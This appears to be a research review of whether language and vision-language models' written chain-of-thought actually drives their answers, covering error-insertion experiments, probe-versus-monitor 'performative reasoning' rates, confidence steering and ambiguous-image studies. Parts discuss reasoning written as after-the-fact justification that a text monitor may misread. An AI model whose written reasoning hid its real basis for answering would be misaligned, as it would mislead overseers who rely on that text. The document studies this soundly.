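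In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, researchers inserted a wrong step 30% of the way into correct reasoning on logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The same DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.2% of the time. After five wrong steps, each separated by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, it was still right 84.9% of the time. So a 7-billion-parameter model with this kind of training recovers well from errors in its thinking. But the tasks were fairly easy for it, because the researchers used only problems that all their models had solved.

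### Answers at the limit of competence

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's accuracy, so they can't separate how hard a task is from how good the model is at it. They conclude that written reasoning constrains the answer more as a model approaches the limit of its competence. Keeping only correct answers strengthens this effect. It removed 42% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions but only 14% of GSM8K, and the remaining BIG-Bench Hard questions probably include many that Gemma only just got right.

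On multiple-choice questions, some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and picks one of four options at random on the rest. If it gets 93% right, as in high-school psychology, about 1 in 40 of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. At 36%, as in college mathematics, the share would be about 6 in 10, and for Llama on the whole of MMLU, about half. Real models don't divide questions this neatly. But an answer the model had barely settled on is easy to overturn, and a solution built around such an answer gives the model little reason to return to it.

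This would also explain why Llama follows so few inserted errors on GSM8K despite getting almost half the problems wrong. GSM8K answers are numbers, which are hard to guess, so when Llama solves a problem, it can probably solve it again after someone changes a step.

If many correct answers are this fragile, even harmless changes to the text might overturn them, but Jia and Mu did not insert any for comparison. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tested seven kinds of edit, including wrong steps and invented facts, and found that paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy most consistently. The paraphrases were smoother and removed expressions of doubt such as "wait". About 15% of sentences in the original reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 8% of the sentences the models wrote after a paraphrase. The effect was modest, since accuracy stayed high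 overall, but it shows that an edit can cause wrong answers without introducing an error.

Jia and Mu do have some evidence that the content of their errors mattered. They measured what share of the words found only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the share was 38% when Gemma gave a wrong answer and 27% when it bypassed the error, which is a clear difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were 1.7% and 0.8%, too low to be much evidence of what caused the wrong answers.

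Varying the model as well as the task can test the competence explanation. Lanham and colleagues had suggested that a model depends on its written reasoning only at a certain level of ability on a task, and no higher. If so, the model that depends most on its reasoning should be larger when the sums are harder. Bentham and colleagues checked this with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They found no such shift, since the 13-billion model changed its answers the most of the three on both two-digit and three-digit addition. However, a test with only three model sizes is coarse.

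Keeping only correct answers also excludes the questions a model gets wrong, which are most common on hard tasks. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* suggests that these cases differ. In the human-labelled data it analyses, 69% of the cases where the written reasoning had not really produced the answer involved wrong answers. Measures based on the model's behaviour could partly separate genuine reasoning from after-the-fact justification when the answer was correct, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong. The rise that Jia and Mu found may therefore not continue once a model starts to fail.

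### Relying on a step or failing to repair it

An inserted error produces a wrong answer only if the model uses the altered step and then fails to repair the damage. The rate of error propagation is roughly the product of the two:

propagation = (share of errors used) × (share of those not repaired)

Suppose that Gemma used the altered step 90% of the time on both GSM8K and multistep arithmetic, but repaired 95% of the errors on GSM8K and only 30% on multistep arithmetic. It would then follow 4.5% of errors on GSM8K and 63% on multistep arithmetic. These rates, which come from invented numbers, are close to the measured ones, even though Gemma uses its reasoning equally on both tasks in this example.

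Jia and Mu classify 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations as bypass and only 1.6% as self-correction. Repair could still be frequent, because a model can correct an error without mentioning it. If Gemma writes "8 apples" after a step that gives 12, it may have ignored the step, or it may have gone back to the question, where the number she bought is still 3. In multistep arithmetic, the correct intermediate result isn't in the question, so the model would have to recalculate it.

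*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct errors because they can't recognise them. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and kept everything else identical. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K solutions with an inserted error, the drop was 97%. These models could evidently recognise many of the errors, but didn't correct them in their own replies.

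Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui traces the gap to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets examined, the typical example contains no phrases like "wait" or "hold on", while examples generated by reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced the gap by 76%, even though over 98% of those examples weren't about mathematics. Models trained to reason showed little or no gap, which fits DeepSeek's low rates of error propagation.

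So some of the errors that Gemma and Llama follow probably reflect a habit of continuing from whatever they have written. That habit would produce a difference between easy and hard tasks only if errors were harder to recognise on hard tasks, which they may well be. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. On multistep arithmetic, OpenAI's older GPT-4 found it 44.0% of the time, while the DeepSeek model that Jia and Mu used found it 88.2% of the time. On sorting words, the same DeepSeek model found it only 16.1% of the time. Gemma wasn't tested, but if it resembles GPT-4, it would miss many errors in multistep arithmetic even when asked to look for them.

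On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed numbers that had been more than doubled about as often as numbers that were off by one (64.5% and 68.1%), and it almost never remarked on either. If it compared each step with its own estimate, the larger errors should stand out more. It seems not to check the numbers at all on these problems, as you would expect if the text is its only record of them.

When a model follows an inserted error, the altered text has affected its answer, whether or not the model could have recognised the error. But a model can also repair errors, so the 3.9% on GSM8K doesn't show that Gemma's reasoning there has no effect on its answers.

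Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) point out in *KisMATH* that a model can often work out from the surrounding text what an altered number should have been. They therefore leave the numbers unchanged and block the model's attention to those tokens in every layer. They tested 15 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to harder competition problems and to problems from GSM8K, the benchmark on which Gemma ignored nearly every inserted error. They found that the mathematical expressions in the solutions do contribute to the final answer. The solutions came from OpenAI's o3 and not from the models under test, so the result shows that models use correct steps they are given, which is not quite the same as depending on their own.

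### Larger models

Jia and Mu tested no model above 9 billion parameters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, from 3 billion parameters up to the leading commercial models of the time. They used only GSM8K, with 100 problems for each kind of error. They gave each model the first steps of a reference solution and had it finish the problem. The steps were either intact or had one equation changed to give a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.

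| Model | Right after a correct start | Right after a wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

All five models had high accuracy when the start was correct, but the wrong equation lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 56 points and didn't lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's. High accuracy on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore errors in its text. However, the correct start raises the small models' scores by solving part of the problem for them, so the tasks were less equal in difficulty across models than it appears from the middle column.

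Llama lost 35 points here, while it followed only 12.4% of the errors that Jia and Mu inserted on the same benchmark. Among other differences, Aravindan and Kejriwal always corrupted the result of a calculation, which the next step is likely to use, and their solutions weren't in the model's own words. Either difference could matter, so the low GSM8K rates seem to reflect the particular errors inserted as well as the easy questions.

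The strong models' resistance to errors on GSM8K fits the hypothesis, because these problems are far below the limit of what they can do. But it doesn't test whether they would follow errors on problems that are hard for them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* comes closer by using competition mathematics, but it includes only problems that even its smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had solved. On those problems, accuracy depended on which model continued the reasoning. When the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B took over altered reasoning that the smallest model had begun, it was usually right on 97% of the problems. When the smallest model took over from QwQ-32B, the figure was 67%. Testing whether a strong model comes to depend on its text, as Gemma does on multistep arithmetic, would require inserting errors into solutions that the strong model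 can only just produce.

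## When the answer is settled before the reasoning ends

Inserting errors shows whether a model follows its text, but not how early the answer was already available. Boppana and colleagues studied this by comparing probes, forced answers and a monitor. They count text as performative reasoning if probes and forced answers can both supply the answer well before the monitor can.

They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on 528 questions from MMLU-Redux and 157 from GPQA-Diamond. A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved at similar rates.

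### The performativity rate

To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's average accuracy over the course of the reasoning. For each 5% of the reasoning, they took the difference between the slope of the probe's curve and the slope of the monitor's. They averaged these differences to get the performativity rate. A rate near 0 means each new stretch of text helps the monitor about as much as it helps the probe.

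In a made-up example, the probe's accuracy rises 13 points, from 85% to 98%, while the monitor's rises 55 points, from 40% to 95%. The rate over the whole text is therefore about 0.42. The table shows the measured rates, including those from a version that uses forced answers instead of the probe.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
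| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is about 35 times higher on MMLU than on GPQA-Diamond, but GPT-OSS's is less than twice as high. GPT-OSS therefore seems to write a fair amount of performative reasoning on the harder benchmark too, although its curves are noisier because it reasons in fewer steps. The probes were trained on MMLU questions, so they might have been weaker on GPQA-Diamond and made the gap there look too small. But forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern.

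Because the rate compares slopes, it doesn't measure a constant gap. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would get a rate of 0. If the probe is nearly perfect from the start, it has little room to improve, so the rate mostly reflects how much the monitor improves as it reads more of the text.

GPQA-Diamond also requires several linked steps, while MMLU mostly tests recall. The contrast could therefore come from the number of steps rather than from difficulty.

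### Model size and training

Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on its outputs. They used only MMLU, because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the small models. In the full-size model, the probe could predict the answer very early. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the smaller models. This fits the hypothesis, since the same question is harder for a weaker model.

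However, the curves for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were largely similar, so size made little difference in that range. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 also differs from the others in its training, not only its size.

How a model was trained may strongly affect whether reasoning changes its answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that eight models gave before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length, did so in 25%. Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards good answers, did so in 24%. All three groups included a model with 32 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.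 The small models in Boppana and colleagues' comparison may have settled on their answers late partly because they were distilled.

The instruction-tuned models were often as accurate as the distilled ones, so models can do equally well on a task and still depend on their written reasoning to very different degrees. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that distilled models learned a general habit of working through problems in writing. The distilled models were also less certain of their answers before they began reasoning.

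Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. In the instruction-tuned models, it hardly changed on most tasks but did change on GPQA. Qwen3-32B, one of the two models trained by reinforcement learning, showed the same pattern. This is evidence that difficulty matters within a single model, though again GPQA is also a different kind of task from the others. In the distilled models, the probability often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the whole text, but the last step often states the answer, and Garcia's experiments showed that a stated answer can strongly influence a small model.

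Two studies that used forced answers found that model size and difficulty mattered less than you might expect. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed in 59% of cases for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 51% for 8 billion, 55% for 14 billion and 68% for 30 billion. They found no consistent trend with size.

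In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence after which the model's confidence in an answer rose the most. In GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged abruptly. Where this sentence came depended mainly on the model family. Across four benchmarks, it came after 13–23% of the text in Google's Gemma 4 and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. The study included only questions the model got wrong without reasoning, so a model can need its written reasoning and still write most of it after reaching a stable answer.

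### Answers that take shape in the text

On some very simple problems, the answer isn't available until the model writes out the steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer and recorded the best result before and during the reasoning. In nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probe predicted A only 18–26% of the time before the reasoning began, but at least 93% of the time during it. The value of B, which takes only one addition, was partly available beforehand, with probe accuracies of 29–67%.

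The models got nearly all of these problems right, so by ordinary accuracy the problems are among the easiest tasks in this section. The models still reached their answers during the written reasoning, apparently because one addition depends on the result of another. This supports the working-memory argument and suggests that the number of dependent steps predicts late answers better than the error rate does.

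Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of a model's internal states with states from a run on a different problem. The final answer often changed to the other problem's answer when they replaced states in the reasoning, but rarely changed when they replaced states in the question. However, the prompt included three worked examples in a fixed format, which indicated that the model would have room to write out each step. The experiment shows that the model didn't calculate the answer in advance, but it may have been able to.

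Datta and colleagues found that how often a model changed its answer while reasoning varied widely by task. When a model had to choose one tool from a list, its answer never changed in 87–99% of cases. The figure was 50–68% for multiple-choice questions and 8–31% for mathematics problems with numerical answers. Some of this difference reflects the answer format, since numbers are harder to guess than options. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, answers changed more often, but 32–67% of the reasoning still came after the last change.

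Ambiguous evidence may also delay the answer. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers had a distilled 14-billion-parameter model play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The model saw the last ten rounds and had to work out its opponent's strategy. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked which strategy it was facing and recorded the probability it gave each option.

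This judgement settled after a median of 29% of the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, 40% against one that always cooperated, 67% against one that played at random, and 88% against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat can look exactly like other strategies over ten rounds. For example, if both players keep defecting, it looks the same as an opponent that always defects. The model's choice of its own move settled only at about 98%, whoever it was playing. The model was distilled, so it may belong to a group that settles late anyway.

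### Backtracking and internal confidence

If a model has already settled on an answer, phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" might be only for show. Boppana and colleagues had a monitor label every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. The labelled steps made up 2.0% of all reasoning steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others.

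Expressions of doubt were about twice as common when the model's internal states were less certain, which suggests that many of them are genuine. But a ratio of two to one is too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, since the highly confident responses still contained a good number of them.

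The timing of the written doubt is less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a 20% shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written doubt tended to come before the shift. The results also changed when Boppana and colleagues used other window sizes. So it's unknown whether the written doubt causes the change in the internal states or reflects it.

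Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted how often models state an answer at which they could plausibly stop. They tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on five benchmarks, from grade-school mathematics to GPQA-Diamond. In about 87% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer repeatedly, on average between 4.7 and 8.6 times per run depending on the model. Across all runs, including those with several different answers, the average was about eight proposals.

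A model that states the same answer six times didn't necessarily have that answer before it began to reason, since it may have needed a long calculation to reach it the first time. In the other 13% of runs, the model proposed at least one other answer, so some of the rechecking may have been useful.

To test for causation, Cheng and colleagues changed the models' internal confidence. They asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal, then found a direction in the internal states that separated high ratings from low ones. When they pushed the states towards high confidence after a proposal that wasn't the last, the models made about 4.2 fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Pushing towards low confidence added about 4.8 proposals and 2,500 tokens. Internal confidence, or something closely related to it, can therefore influence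 how much a model backtracks.

The length of the reasoning is a poor substitute for such measurements. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, together with the steps that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, took to solve them. The number of steps A* needs exactly measures each maze's difficulty. On new mazes of the same type, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed this measure. On some other types, the relationship disappeared. On grids with no walls, the model sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens, and it found a valid path in 5 of 100 cases.

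Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects how familiar a problem is, not how much computation it requires. But an empty grid, though easy for A*, is very hard for a model that fails on it 95% of the time. If difficulty is measured relative to the model, long reasoning there is not so surprising. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that full-scale reasoning models do reason longer on harder questions, but that for any one question, the shorter attempts tend to be better.

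### Whether the later text can still change the answer

Once a probe can predict the answer, the rest of the text may still have a causal role, although the savings from stopping early seem to suggest otherwise. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe is confident saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The trade-off between tokens saved and accuracy depends on the confidence threshold. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

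These figures show that most of the later text is unnecessary for most answers, but they don't rule out that it can change an answer. Similarly, adding up a column of numbers a second time usually gives the same total. Skipping the second attempt would make little difference on average, but you would miss any mistakes it would have caught.

In one of Boppana and colleagues' own examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. It first applied Python 2 rules, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the probe's prediction and the written answer changed. A system that stopped the reasoning when the probe reached 80% confidence would have given the Python 2 answer.

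Later text can also make things worse. In the games against tit-for-tat, the model often ended up misidentifying its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports that in 94.6% of the rounds that ended this way, the model had identified the right opponent earlier and then abandoned it. Its judgement fluctuated a lot in these games, so it may sometimes have reached the right answer by chance. Even so, an early reading of the internal states would have been a poor guide to the final one.

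A probe may also be detecting the name a model is about to write rather than a decision, because the model must represent that name internally whether or not it will choose that candidate. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles in which the reasoning weighs several candidates. Using the internal states of Qwen3.5-4B at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted the upcoming name 97% of the time, while another predicted the final answer only 22% of the time, barely above chance.

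The result reversed on MMLU. In Qwen3-8B, the probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the text would mention. Even before the text had referred to any option, it read the final answer with an accuracy 40 points above the baseline. So the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU are probably not just upcoming words. But Han and colleagues changed the task, the model and the type of probe at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

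### Changing the text or the internal states

Researchers have to change the later text to find out whether it matters. Scalena and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition. They altered a share of the numbers in the reasoning by up to 5, either before or after the point where the answer had stabilised, and then forced the model to answer.

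| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, altered before that point | Answer kept, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison isn't quite even. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later numbers, they left the correct earlier working in place, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they deleted everything that followed. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed. Errors in text that a model doesn't need can therefore still affect its answer, although some of those changes may have come from altered digits in a stated answer. Scalena and colleagues also warn against treating the later text as useless.

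The other option is to change the internal states and see whether the answer changes too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe given one case of each outcome could tell which was which more than 90% of the time. The researchers then pushed the internal states towards or away from a tool call. The strongest push reversed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none.

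The reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music, but after the push, its reasoning leads to setting the volume to 100.

This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the direction can influence the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing the model along that direction while it wrote, so they didn't show that the state before the reasoning fixes the outcome. Their results suggest that the reasoning contributes. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards a tool call succeeded in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first and in 29% when it didn't. If the reasoning had no effect, the two figures should be about the same, unless the push had more effect because it acted on more tokens.

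Changing a model's internal states can also disrupt its writing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers removed the direction associated with the answer from models solving logic puzzles with invented words. In one case, this corrected a wrong answer, which suggests that the direction had helped cause the mistake. In another, the text broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word. If the model can no longer write normally, a changed answer is weak evidence about whether it had decided early.

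A cleaner experiment would change the internal states only before the reasoning starts and then let the model write undisturbed. A second would leave the states alone until a probe can predict the answer with high confidence, then replace the rest of the text with coherent reasoning towards a different answer. Running both on easy and hard questions of the same kind would show whether an early answer on an easy question is fixed or just rarely challenged.

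When Cheng and colleagues pushed Olmo 3 32B slightly towards high confidence from the first token, its accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K (95.4% to 94.8%) but fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on the harder AIME 2026. When they waited 5,000 tokens before pushing, its AIME accuracy was 79.2%. They think too much confidence early on makes the model skip backtracking it needs on hard problems. But AIME has only 30 problems, which the model attempted four times each, so the five-point drop is a difference of six answers out of 120.

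## Ambiguous images and questions on which people disagree

The experiments described so far used questions with correct answers. Ambiguous images test another part of the hypothesis, that written reasoning breaks ties between possible readings of an image. If it does, words should sway what a model reports seeing mainly when the image supports more than one reading. Researchers have tested this in some detail with words they supplied, but much less with reasoning the model wrote.

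### Words added to an ambiguous picture

Bistable images, such as the duck-rabbit drawing, can be seen in two incompatible ways, and people usually see only one at a time. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, showed such images to nine vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Because a model may have memorised the famous drawing, they also generated 50 new pictures that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit at another. They asked each model to list the animals, started its reply with "I see a", and recorded the probabilities of the next word.

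They then added a cue to the question, such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, the first-letter cues raised the probability of the cued animal to 0.23–0.43 on the ambiguous pictures. On pictures that clearly showed only the other animal, the same cues left it at 0.03–0.05. Most of the other models behaved similarly, but in SmolVLM even the strongest first-letter cue changed the probability of "rabbit" by less than 0.01.

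So words can change what a model reports seeing mainly when the picture can be read in more than one way. As in the earlier log-odds example, this doesn't mean that the models gave words more weight for those pictures. An animal that isn't in the picture starts with a probability near zero, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.04 is a larger shift in log-odds than a rise from 0.1 to 0.33.

The first-letter cues may also have affected word choice more than interpretation of the picture. When the picture clearly showed a rabbit, the cue "d" made LLaVA less likely to say "rabbit", but the lost probability went mainly to deer, dog and donkey, not duck. Cues about meaning, such as Easter, had weaker effects on answers about the ambiguous pictures.

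Takatsuki and colleagues also traced how the cues worked inside LLaVA. Most of the effect came from the processing of the text itself, and only about 3% came from directing the model's attention to the rabbit's mouth or the duck's beak. If the same is true of words that a model writes, writing "probably a pedestrian" would favour that answer without changing which parts of the image the model attends to.

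The models rarely reported both animals. Even at the angle where LLaVA was evenly split between duck and rabbit, replies that named more than one animal got only about 10% of the probability. Such replies got at least 98% when a picture showed a duck and a rabbit side by side. Asking the models to describe the picture and think step by step did little to change this pattern. Someone who reads such a description would therefore seldom learn that the picture can be seen in another way.

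### Weighing a passage against a blurred picture

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) varied the clarity of both text and images. Each of their 2,765 questions came with a passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, the passage describes a grey sky, but the photograph shows a blue one. They blurred the image at six levels and replaced between none and all of the passage's words with random ones, also in six steps. For each of the 36 combinations, they measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer in four small open models.

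They also measured each model's preference from the question alone (its prior), and how far the passage alone and the image alone moved the log-odds from there. They then tested whether a simple rule could predict the preference when the model had both:

log-odds = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

An ideal observer with two independent pieces of evidence would follow this rule with both weights equal to 1. Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from cases where they had degraded at most one source, then used those weights to predict the results when they had degraded both. The table shows how accurate the predictions were and the range of the weights across three sets of questions.

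| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 |

Replacing the rule with the assumption that a model simply follows whichever source makes it more confident lowered R² by 0.22 to 0.35, so the models evidently blend the two sources. Two of them are also biased toward images, giving image evidence close to or well over one and a half times the weight of text evidence. They can still follow the passage because it states its answer outright, while an image needs interpreting. When neither source was degraded, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Barua and colleagues suggest that this explains much of what earlier researchers had called a "blind faith in text".

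The most important result for the hypothesis is that the rule fit almost no better when Barua and colleagues let the text weight change with the strength of the image evidence (R² rose by at most 0.001). The weights also carried over when they blacked out pixels instead of blurring the image, and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them. So a passage decides the answer more often when the image is blurred, apparently because the image evidence is weaker and not because the model gives the words more weight.

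However, Barua and colleagues supplied the passages themselves, as Takatsuki and colleagues did with the cues. A passage adds information, whereas a model that writes "probably a pedestrian" is restating what it got from the image. An ideal observer would give that restatement no extra weight. A model that treated the restatement like a passage from someone else would count the same evidence twice and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

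Barua and colleagues did let the models reason in one check, which covered 300 questions per model at every level of blur and scrambling. They turned the questions into multiple choice, asked each one with the options in both orders, and kept the cases where the model chose the same answer both times. They compared this choice with the model's preference without reasoning. The two agreed 63–69% of the time, depending on the model, in the third of cases where that preference had been weakest, and 82–94% of the time in the third where it had been strongest.

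You would expect this if written reasoning mattered more for ambiguous inputs. But random variation would also change answers most often when the choice was close, and some of the changes may come from the switch to multiple choice. Nobody altered the reasoning, so the comparison can't show that the reasoning caused the changes.

### What models write about pictures

Most studies of written reasoning in vision-language models have tested whether the text reports what mattered in the picture, not whether the answer depends on the text.

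*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from a picture. It measured how far this shifted the model's answer probabilities and checked whether the model's text mentioned the object. If the text reflects what influenced the answer, it should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. Across eight open models, the correlation between shift and mention averaged 0.200 and 0.129 on two sets of questions when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.303 and 0.264 when they answered first and explained afterwards.

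The test measures whether the text names what mattered in the picture. This may be easier for a model once it has its answer, even though only reasoning written before the answer can influence it.

The researchers also ran pictures through the editor without removing anything, to check whether the editing itself changed answers. In the one model they checked, it changed 8.0% of answers when the model reasoned first and 3.6% when it answered first. Removing an object changed 13.8% and 9.4%, respectively. Reasoning first may therefore make answers more sensitive to tiny changes in a picture, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

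Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, graded pairs of nearly identical pictures by how hard the difference was to see. They asked each model whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different, then counted how often the two answers contradicted each other. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
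| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.5% | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.5% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 23.0% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

Lv and colleagues emphasise the rise in the three commercial models, which they attribute to guessing and reliance on habits of language when the pictures are hard to tell apart. But in seven of the nine open models, contradictions were less common on hard pairs than on easy ones. This may be because a model that misses the difference completely will say "same" both times and so won't contradict itself. A low contradiction rate therefore isn't necessarily a good sign. The rates also measure only how stable the answers are, not whether they depend on written reasoning.

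In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) altered models' own reasoning. They separated the steps that describe the image from the steps that draw conclusions, and found that correct answers can follow wrong descriptions and wrong answers can follow correct ones. They then used a detector model to flag wrong descriptions. ThinkLite-VL, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, rewrote each flagged step and continued from there. The table shows the results on MMVP, a benchmark of visual perception.

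| Detector | Wrong descriptions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Claude and Qwen removed nearly the same share of wrong descriptions, but accuracy rose with Claude and fell with Qwen. If the answers had followed the descriptions, accuracy should have risen with both. The differences are only a few points, so chance may explain some of them. A rewrite also changes everything the model writes afterwards, and being told that a description is wrong may give the model a clue about the image.

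Outside robotics and driving, no published study seems to have both graded the ambiguity of images and altered a model's own reasoning about them. Lv and colleagues graded difficulty without altering the reasoning, while Uppaal and colleagues altered the reasoning about ungraded images. The duck-rabbit pictures would suit such an experiment because turning them gradually shifts the evidence from one animal to the other. A researcher could let a model reason about a picture at each angle, change "this looks like a duck" to "this looks like a rabbit", and measure the shift in log-odds. This would test whether a model's own words affect its answer more when an image is ambiguous, which is still unknown.

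### When the difficulty lies in seeing

Written reasoning may help little if the model missed the relevant detail. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* about tasks that are easy to see but hard to put into words, such as judging whether two line segments cross.

A typical vision-language model first uses an encoder to turn the image into vectors (lists of numbers), then converts these into a form its language model can process. Each stage can lose detail. Gao and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the error in the answer is at most proportional to the sum of the two losses. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that any mistakes will happen. Their stronger argument is that if two drawings, one with crossing lines and one where the lines just miss, produce identical vectors, the model cannot tell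 them apart, however long it reasons. They report that step-by-step reasoning often brought only limited improvement on their own test of such tasks.

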